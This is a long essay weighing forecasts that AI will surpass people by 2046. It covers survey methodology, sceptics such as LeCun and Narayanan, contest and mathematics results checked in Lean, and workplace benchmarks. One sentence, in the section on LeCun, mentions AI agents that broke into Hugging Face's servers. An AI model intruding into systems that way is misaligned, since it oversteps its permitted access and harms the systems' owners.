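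The chance of HLMI by 2046 depends on the shape of the forecast curve as well as its midpoint. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers from the 2023 round in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* On AI Impacts' curve, the chance of HLMI reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. It rose by nearly two percentage points a year before the midpoint and by about half a point a year after it. If the December 2024 curve has a similar shape, the chance rises by two to eight points between 2042 and 2046. The 2023 curve for FAOL, which reached 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, gives about 16% by 2046. The FAOL midpoint has since moved 18 years earlier, so the newer figure is probably a few points higher.

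| Forecast | Date of the answers | What has to happen | Chance by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, occupations | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | About 16% |
| Expert panel, experts | Spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 33% |
| Expert panel, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | About 38% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 52–58% |
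| Samotsvety | January 2023 | A machine passes a hard Turing test | About 57% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | One system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test | Slightly over 75% |

Samotsvety and Metaculus give the highest figures partly because they chose events that are easier to achieve. A system could pass for a person in conversation and still be too expensive to replace anyone, or unable to wire a house.

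The AI Impacts and panel figures are harder to reconcile. HLMI is a stricter standard than the panel's AGI, so it should be less likely by any given date, yet the researchers gave it a much higher chance. The HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption, which explains some of the gap. But even if AGI were certain to arrive this century, the panel's figure would be 41%, at least 11 points below the researchers' figure for HLMI.

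Part of the remaining difference may arise because the panellists were forecasting when more than half of them would *agree* that AGI exists, which could easily be years after it first does. In a poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, 22.3% said AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). If AGI arrives gradually, with a growing minority convinced each year, machines could do the work before most of the panel agrees that AGI exists.

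This style of question has misled readers before. The panel's first report included a question on which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match the world in 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticised its framing. The Institute had also presented the answers as plain probabilities, but corrected the wording after criticism from the blogger titotal and others, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. In the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario, which is a forecast of a vote share rather than a 23% chance of rapid progress. The AGI question has less of this problem because the experts did give a probability, though it is the probability of a majority verdict.

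### The 56-year gap

The most serious problem with the AI Impacts dates is the gap between those for tasks and those for occupations. AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, so the two sets of respondents were alike and the gap must come from the questions. It has shrunk since 2022 but remains 56 years. Portfolio reports that the surveyors still can't fully explain it, though they think the definitions and the wording may both contribute.

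In the raw answers from 2023, which need no curve-fitting, some researchers supplied a probability and others a number of years.

| Answers in 2023 | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Middle 70% of those answers | 4% to 75% | 0% to 30% |
| Median wait for an even chance | 20 years | 70 years |

The estimated chance of practically the same event within twenty years was 50%, 30% or 2%, depending on the question. Only the 50% answer is an even bet, and it came from people who were asked about tasks and gave a year.

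The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in at least two ways besides the words "task" and "occupation". The assumption that science continues undisturbed applies only to the HLMI question. Researchers also had to think about automating a series of particular jobs before they reached the FAOL question. A researcher who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to believe that a machine will soon do every job, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to suggest a list of things done on a computer. Jobs may be harder to automate than the tasks in them, but 56 years seems far too large a gap for that alone to explain.

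Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one and pools the answers with equal weight. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, so the chance by the end of 2046 would be about one in five instead of even. Pooling stops people from choosing whichever number they like, which is a real danger. Of seven academic papers that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations. But if one of the two questions confused respondents, pooling mixes their confusion into the answer. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

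### Averaging people who disagree

Part of the move to 2073 also comes from how the probabilities for each year are combined. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's answers, and Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose seven researchers out of ten give an event a 5% chance and the other three give it 90%. The mean is about 30% and the median is 5%. Both methods are valid, but the mean gives some weight to the confident minority, while the median describes the researcher in the middle.

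The choice between mean and median matters little for tasks over twenty years, because the mean answer in 2023 was 35% and the median was 30%. It matters more for occupations, where the mean was 12%, six times the median. Researchers were also split on occupations. Many were nearly certain that full automation would happen by the end of this century, and many others were nearly certain that it would not.

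Averaging the dates doesn't work. In 2023 the mean wait for an even chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers. Statisticians often recommend averaging based on odds instead, which gives more weight to extreme forecasts. But a single answer of exactly 0% can then reduce the group's forecast to zero, and many respondents gave 0%. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The type of curve he fitted to each person's answers made hardly any difference to the combined result.

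Grace accepts much of this. She lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's serious weaknesses and says the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average. In the survey's defence, she says AI Impacts deliberately asks the same thing in several ways to expose the inconsistency, and reports it. She also points out that the group's combined judgment could still be good even if most of its members are far off. That is true when their errors cancel out, but much less so when the wording of a question pushes everyone who reads it in the same direction.

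### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take a survey in 2024 did not reply. The previous survey was answered by 15% of those invited, and a reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

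AI Impacts replies that response rates of this size are normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people is only about 10%. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey.

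These replies deal well with most critics' concern, that frightened researchers inflated the survey's estimates of extinction risk, but they help less with dates. An invitation about the future of AI progress could easily attract people who are excited about rapid progress, and the fact that participants finished the survey is not evidence about those who never started it. The best evidence on dates is that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to take part and, as a group, expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for that would make the survey's estimated date earlier.

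Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of the survey's framing and of its links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money is paid to respondents in order to reduce bias. Like the dispute over non-response, this one is mostly about extinction and has little bearing on when machines will overtake people.

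The shortage of staff from the leading AI companies is more important. The surveyors think these researchers are probably underrepresented, because their companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were clearly more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself. Including more company staff in the AI Impacts sample would therefore probably have produced earlier dates. It is less clear that those dates would have been more accurate, since staff share the company leaders' inside view and financial interest.

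### Forecasts that predate autumn 2026

The AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when they were published. By February 2026, little more than a year after researchers gave them, the leading models' time horizon on software tasks had grown more than tenfold. We can't know how far the researchers would have moved their dates in response, but there is little reason to think they would have moved them later.

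The panel's answers are much more recent, but progress was already outpacing them while the survey was open. The median expert thought that the longest software task a model could complete with 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. The experts gave eight-hour tasks an even chance by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is under six months at the recent pace and under ten at the slower long-run pace, so the experts' date implied a sharp slowdown that had not begun. This is a good reason to think the panel was too cautious about software, but a weaker reason to bring forward its date for AGI, which also depends on every other office job.

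None of the forecasts converted to 2046 reflects October's surge of AI mathematics or METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The Cybernews poll, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, is at least close to those events. In it, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so 66% placed it no later than 2031. The sample was small, at 103 people, and Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, with no limit on cost. More than half of the respondents also thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so either many expect that breakthrough very soon or they did not think hard about how the two answers fit together. They were more cautious about superintelligence, but Playtech reports that only 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

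## The view that it will take much longer

Critics of the twenty-year forecast make three objections that are easy to confuse. The first is that today's methods lack an essential part of intelligence. The second is that economies take decades to absorb a new technology, however capable it is. The third is that "surpassing human intelligence" isn't a single event and so can't have a date. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and some weaken a forecast about what machines will be able to do by the end of 2046 much more than others.

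### What today's models may lack

Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the argument that human-level AI will take longer because current systems lack essential abilities. He helped to invent the type of neural network behind modern image recognition, won the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025. In April 2026 he said that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on language models reaching human-level intelligence, and called the idea "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He was more measured in Seoul in October, when he said that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which involve predictable sequences, but that most of the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

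On 30 November, IT之家 reported the calculation he uses to make this point. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. Each token is roughly a word and takes up about three bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain.

30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

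16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much raw data through sight as the largest models get from their training text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation proves less than he thinks. Bytes are a poor measure of information, because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. Children born blind receive none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up intelligent. Developers also now train leading models on images and sound as well as text, and then add reinforcement learning.

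LeCun's objection to how the models learn is stronger. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and a system that tries to predict each pixel wastes computation on details like fluttering leaves. LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict the results of actions so that a machine can compare them before choosing one. According to Fortune (2026), his version works with something closer to objects and concepts than to pixels.

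As evidence of the gap, he points out that no robot can do what a cat can, and that nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The driving example is about how quickly people learn, but the forecast is about how well machines perform, and a machine that needs a million times more practice than a teenager can still become the better driver. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who are sceptics of another kind, describe self-driving cars as already safer than humans in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Slow learning is a bigger handicap in tasks like hostile takeovers, where practice is scarce and, unlike driving, can't be simulated on a large scale.

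In February LeCun also said that agents can't exist without predicting the consequences of their actions, and that language models can't do this, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers five months later seem to contradict this. He could fairly reply that a computer network is far more predictable than a kitchen, but much paid work is done on computer networks.

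Other critics are more worried about generalisation, the ability to handle cases unlike those in the training data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise poorly and need to be combined with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his tests of abstract reasoning, thinks people build their concepts from a few "atoms of meaning" they can recombine when they meet something new.

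The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan took up Chollet's idea in a conference keynote in July. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) adds that people improve their concepts while they work on a problem, which is why sleeping on it helps. Today's models can't do this. An agent can keep notes and read them later, but its weights normally don't change after training. Narayanan found that most research on "continual learning", which ought to fix this, aims instead to stop models from forgetting old skills when they learn new ones.

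Narayanan called these ideas hypotheses, and later events have weakened one of his examples. He said language models seemed nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, except possibly in a few narrow areas of mathematics. The October surge in AI mathematics followed three months later. Narayanan can reply that proofs are easy to check and that he always expected AI to do best on checkable work. But that reply narrows his objection from creativity in general to creativity whose results are hard to check.

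Some evidence supports the smaller objection. Narayanan's team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have written up but not made public. The agents can't look up the answer, and the researchers, who have thought about the problem for months, can judge the attempt. Kapoor and colleagues reported in November that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This evidence comes from only two case studies, according to *At a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's list of the group's essays, but it fits METR's finding that models could not design a useful test of AI.

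### Whether the missing parts will take twenty years

Even if LeCun is right about language models, the forecast fails only if researchers need more than twenty years to find and build what is missing. Suppose someone gives today's methods just a one-in-ten chance of being enough by 2046. That person should still call the forecast an even bet if, supposing today's methods fall short, they give researchers a 44% chance of supplying the rest in time:

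0.1 + (0.9 × 0.44) ≈ 0.5

LeCun has given no date in these recent statements, though the Hindustan Times paraphrases him as saying that AGI is "years away". He seems to expect an answer well before 2046, since he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. It raised $1.03 billion in March, and he has indicated that it may have no product for about five years, according to FutureSearch. The company also gives him a financial reason to criticise language models, just as other company leaders have a reason to praise them. FutureSearch puts the chance that a world model beats the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028 at 15%.

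Other people who reject the shortest forecasts also give dates within twenty years. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and at Davos in January, Hassabis said human-level AGI was five to ten years away.

The best argument for a later date is that nobody can predict when a discovery will be made. If the missing idea is hard to find, the search could take forty years, and the people looking would have no way of telling. That is a good reason to keep a substantial probability on dates after 2046, but not to put most of the probability there, especially now that so many people, and increasingly AI systems, are looking.

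### The 2025 survey on scaling

Many researchers shared LeCun's doubts about scaling in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder, which reported the result, lists long-term planning, continuous learning and a basic understanding of the real world among the skills current systems struggle with.

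People usually quote the figure as 76% of 475 researchers, which may be wrong because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the figure is 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people who chose the topic. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, compared with 19% in corporate research. Academics were the more sceptical group in the interviews by Field and colleagues.

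The survey question also gave no date, which is a larger problem for anyone citing it against the twenty-year forecast. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to produce AGI by 2035.

It's also unclear whether "current approaches" include reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which was only beginning to spread when the association prepared its report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Since then the leading time horizon on software tasks has grown more than tenfold. Neither answer helps the case for a long wait, because scaling has already achieved a lot if this training counts as a current approach, and researchers have added an important new method very quickly if it doesn't.

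The same ambiguity affects another of the survey's results. 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which is close to Marcus's position. Agents now routinely write and run programs, which are symbolic, but it is debatable whether a language model with a programming tool is the hybrid that Marcus wanted.

The closest thing to a follow-up is the small Cybernews poll of October 2026. Most respondents expected AGI by 2031, even though more than half thought it needed a breakthrough.

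### AI as normal technology

Narayanan is better known for *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay he and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually and under human direction. They reject the idea that AI is a separate, superintelligent species.

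The argument for a longer timeline divides progress into stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay of the same name, illustrate the stages with software. A language model is a new capability, a code editor built around the model is a product, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. The last and slowest stage is adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. A better model speeds up the first stage but does little to speed up the last. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of this are well known.

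This is why the quality of new models isn't evidence for or against their view. In a guide they published in September 2025 on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they said that impacts would be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They noted that nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They also noted that the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Both figures are now old, and the first probably reflects an awkward menu as much as people's slowness to change their habits, since use rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically.

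Software engineering is their main test case, because AI has advanced furthest there. Narayanan divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and being answerable for failures. He reckons each part is about a third of the work, and that AI has so far compressed only the writing. If AI cut the writing to nothing and left the rest alone, the whole job would go only 1.5 times faster:

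1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

Kokotajlo expects a 20-fold uplift at the Automated Coder. If that uplift covers the programmer's whole job and not the coding alone, AI would have to remove 95% of the work. The two camps therefore disagree about whether AI will take over the deciding and delivering. So far the evidence favours Narayanan. In July 2026 he told Persuasion that AI was writing most code and the number of software engineers was still growing (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*). Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes Chollet's similar observation that AI doesn't yet do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end.

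Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, replied that existing companies need a person to blame when things go wrong, but new companies designed around AI might organise themselves differently and replace much more human judgment. Narayanan agreed that this was a key point of disagreement. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow and that benchmarks overstate usefulness, but argues that the essay understates how far AI could change what it means to be human.

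The twenty-year forecast is about feasibility, so defending it requires neither reply. In his keynote, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here, in the sense that today's models could transform the economy once people remove the barriers to using them. He thought the process might take "a couple of decades", and two decades from July 2026 ends in July 2046, inside the forecast's window. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study the barriers, and said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly.

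One of the barriers, unreliability, is a limit on what machines can do. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, and a company could then hand those tasks over. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which Narayanan calls "pretty useless". His team measured agents' consistency, their resistance to small changes in conditions, their ability to recognize failure and the damage their failures do. Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Twenty years at that slow pace would add 50 to 100 points, so the trend is compatible with the forecast. It doesn't prove that machines will be reliable by 2046, because the gains may well shrink as the easy failures disappear.

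Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI starts to improve itself. They usually respond to self-improvement by saying that the important obstacles lie outside the machine, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials that a medical treatment needs however clever its inventor. This is a good argument against the claim that AI will suddenly transform society, but a much weaker one against the claim that AI will become a better inventor than humans. They decline to give a scenario for 2035 or 2045 when asked, so nobody can convert their view into a probability for 2046.

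### Whether intelligence is one quantity

If general intelligence doesn't exist, all the dates predicted for it could be meaningless. "We don't have general intelligence at all," LeCun said in February. He thinks people's intelligence seems general to them only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to understand, and he notes that computers have long been better at chess, route planning and solving equations. He would rather aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", according to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, an interview in a newsletter linked to an investor in AMI Labs.

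Narayanan divides the usual idea of AGI into separate kinds of progress: AI could design its own successor, think like a person, transform the economy or become superintelligent. He argues that none of these implies any other. He compares forecasters to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from a distance but must tell them apart to land on one.

This is a sound objection to "AI will be smarter than us by 2046". Forecasters can meet it by naming the tasks, as the AI Impacts surveys do, but they still have to choose how to count them. One way is to give each kind of task a weight, such as its share of working hours, and a date when machines surpass people at it. Machines surpass people at "most" tasks once the tasks they are better at make up more than half the total weight. In an invented example, the dates are 2030 for programming and analysis, 2040 for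 other office work and 2055 for physical work. The shares of working hours below are also invented.

| | Programming and analysis | Other office work | Physical work | Machines surpass people at most work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2040 |
| Country B | 5% | 25% | 70% | 2055 |

The same machines meet the forecast in one country but miss it by nine years in the other. Asking about *every* task, as the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question does, removes the need to weight tasks. But HLMI may be impossible if the definition is read strictly, because no machine can do better than a careful person at noughts and crosses.

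Narayanan and Kapoor think a surprising number of real tasks have a ceiling of this kind. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too fast. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for skill in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human skill comes mainly from training and tools, and that those tools will include AI.

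A ceiling is a much better argument against superintelligence than against the twenty-year forecast. If people are already close to the limit, a machine can't far exceed them, but it needs only a small advantage to outperform them, and a lower price might be enough to replace them. The point about tools is a stronger objection to the forecast. If the comparison is with a person using the best AI available, machines surpass people only when the person contributes nothing. That is likely to happen later than a machine beating the same person working alone. The HLMI definition requires the machines to be unaided but doesn't specify what tools the human workers have.

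Precise definitions solve much of this. Alexander defined AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, according to a reader who quotes him on Astral Codex Ten. That forecast is useful because it can be proved wrong, but it leaves out manual work, a tenth of knowledge work jobs and everything people do without pay. Someone could also accept the forecast, which is about jobs, and still deny that the machines are more intelligent than the people they replace.

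## What task-by-task surpassing shows so far

Machines have been surpassing people at one task after another for decades. The simplest argument for the twenty-year forecast is that this will continue until hardly any tasks are left. The strength of this argument depends on which tasks machines already do better than people and how each comparison was made.

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players alive, by four games to one. Both matches had a clear winner, but neither machine could do anything else, and success at chess did not lead quickly to success at Go, which took another 19 years. General language models achieved most of the victories of 2025 and 2026, so those victories are much more relevant to a forecast about almost every task.

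### Contests against people

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems over two days. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of them and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to The Independent's *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold* (2025). The organisers confirmed only DeepMind's result, because OpenAI hadn't entered. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* (2025) reports that OpenAI ran its own test under the same time limits, without internet or tools, and had three former Olympiad winners mark the proofs. OpenAI said it had built the model for general reasoning and hadn't trained it specifically for the Olympiad.

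Many teenagers win gold each year, so these results didn't put the models above the best contestants. A year later the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, AFP reported in July 2026. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV. Nobody can score above full marks, so the Olympiad can no longer measure how far ahead the models are.

The same happened in university programming. At the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading student contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. That summer another OpenAI model took second place in the AtCoder heuristics finals, where it wrote code for almost ten hours. The reinforcement learning system behind the Olympiad result also helped train the AtCoder model and an agent for everyday computer tasks, according to an OpenAI researcher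 cited by The Decoder. Deep Blue's methods did not carry over to other tasks in this way.

Forecasting is a useful test because contestants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so no person or machine can look up the answers. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AFP reported that no AI had won it before. But an open contest may not attract the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025.

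Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at this kind of forecasting, and so far they are right. The bots quickly caught up with the professionals and then stayed level with them through the spring and summer of 2026, as we would expect if the bots had reached a ceiling. But two seasons are too few to tell whether they have reached one or their progress has only paused.

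### Open problems in mathematics

Contest setters already know the solutions to their problems, and the same is true of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. The best score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. An open problem has no known solution, so a machine that solves one has succeeded where everyone who tried before had failed.

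The early results were modest. In spring 2025, mathematicians tried Google's AlphaEvolve system on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

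The results from September 2026 onwards are much stronger than the earlier ones. The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. The proof covers a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth external force, which is one of the versions in the official prize problem. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

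OpenAI says the agents did the mathematics, but people managed the project. OpenAI's staff started agents on every open Millennium Prize problem. After the agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between the groups.

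In October, people did much less. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released the results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and that a single agent produced nearly all of them from a single prompt. HLMI requires machines to be unaided, and these results come much closer to that than Navier–Stokes does.

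Among them was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered the work towards the right analogy, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

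The fourth famous result came on 2 December, when Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model constructed a counterexample.

### How anyone knows the proofs are right

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, too long for a person to check by reading. He wrote it with Claude in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean users write the theorem and every inference as code, and a small program called a kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The kernel can't detect that somebody has proved the wrong theorem, so people still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

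The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both parts within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers by different programmers accepted the result. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

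In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three kernels. It also confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, as the famous problem does. Mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, so a careless statement could have made an old result look new.

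The third result of the autumn shows why it matters exactly which statement was proved. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, is mathematically well defined. Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half of that Millennium Prize problem, whether the theory allows massless particles, remains open. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that even the first half doesn't count, because the official description requires the solver to establish further properties beyond this weak form of existence.

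The October results were checked less thoroughly. At first, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs.

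### What the mathematics results measure

The release contained 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, although a group can contain more than one result. By another count in thezvi's post, it covered 90 problems on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, or 18%. A good mathematician given three hours for each of the same 4,000 problems would probably solve almost none, so even this low success rate is evidence of a very large lead, although most of the problems remain unsolved.

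Part of that lead comes from the amount of work a machine can do. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told The Economist (in a report carried by Mint) that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. A company can now run thousands of copies of a patient expert, so whether each copy is more brilliant than Balaban hardly matters to a forecast about who does the work.

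The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that this way of working puts technical validity ahead of understanding and accountability. It complains that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, which the Lean and Mathlib communities answered a few hours later, and that nobody understands the proof, which is much harder to answer. The Yang–Mills physicists also said they "do not claim to fully understand" OpenAI's 1,147-page written argument. Mathematicians explain ideas and choose questions as well as prove theorems, so AI can surpass them at proving without surpassing them at mathematics as a whole. This gap may not last, because models can also write explanations. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* notes that outside groups had agents producing explanatory documents within hours of the Lean code's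 release.

### Ordinary work

Few jobs produce an answer that a program can mark, so researchers usually have to ask people to judge how well AI does everyday work.

For GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71%. The tasks came with full instructions and the necessary files, which a real client may take weeks to provide.

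The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as designing a building or producing an animated video. The 240 projects took people an average of about 29 hours each. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

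Two tests of paid work in the same autumn gave scores of nearly 50% and 2.5%. Much of the difference comes from the length of the projects and from formats such as video and 3D models, which text-trained systems handled badly. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% is better read as a starting point than as today's level. Quoting only one of these figures could make AI look either almost as good as a professional or almost useless.

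The broadest study of this kind is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT. They started from the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, wrote 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks, and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work then rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

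| Standard | Share of answers that met it, all 41 models | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits (7 or more) | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least an average worker's quality (8 or more) | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 78–91% |

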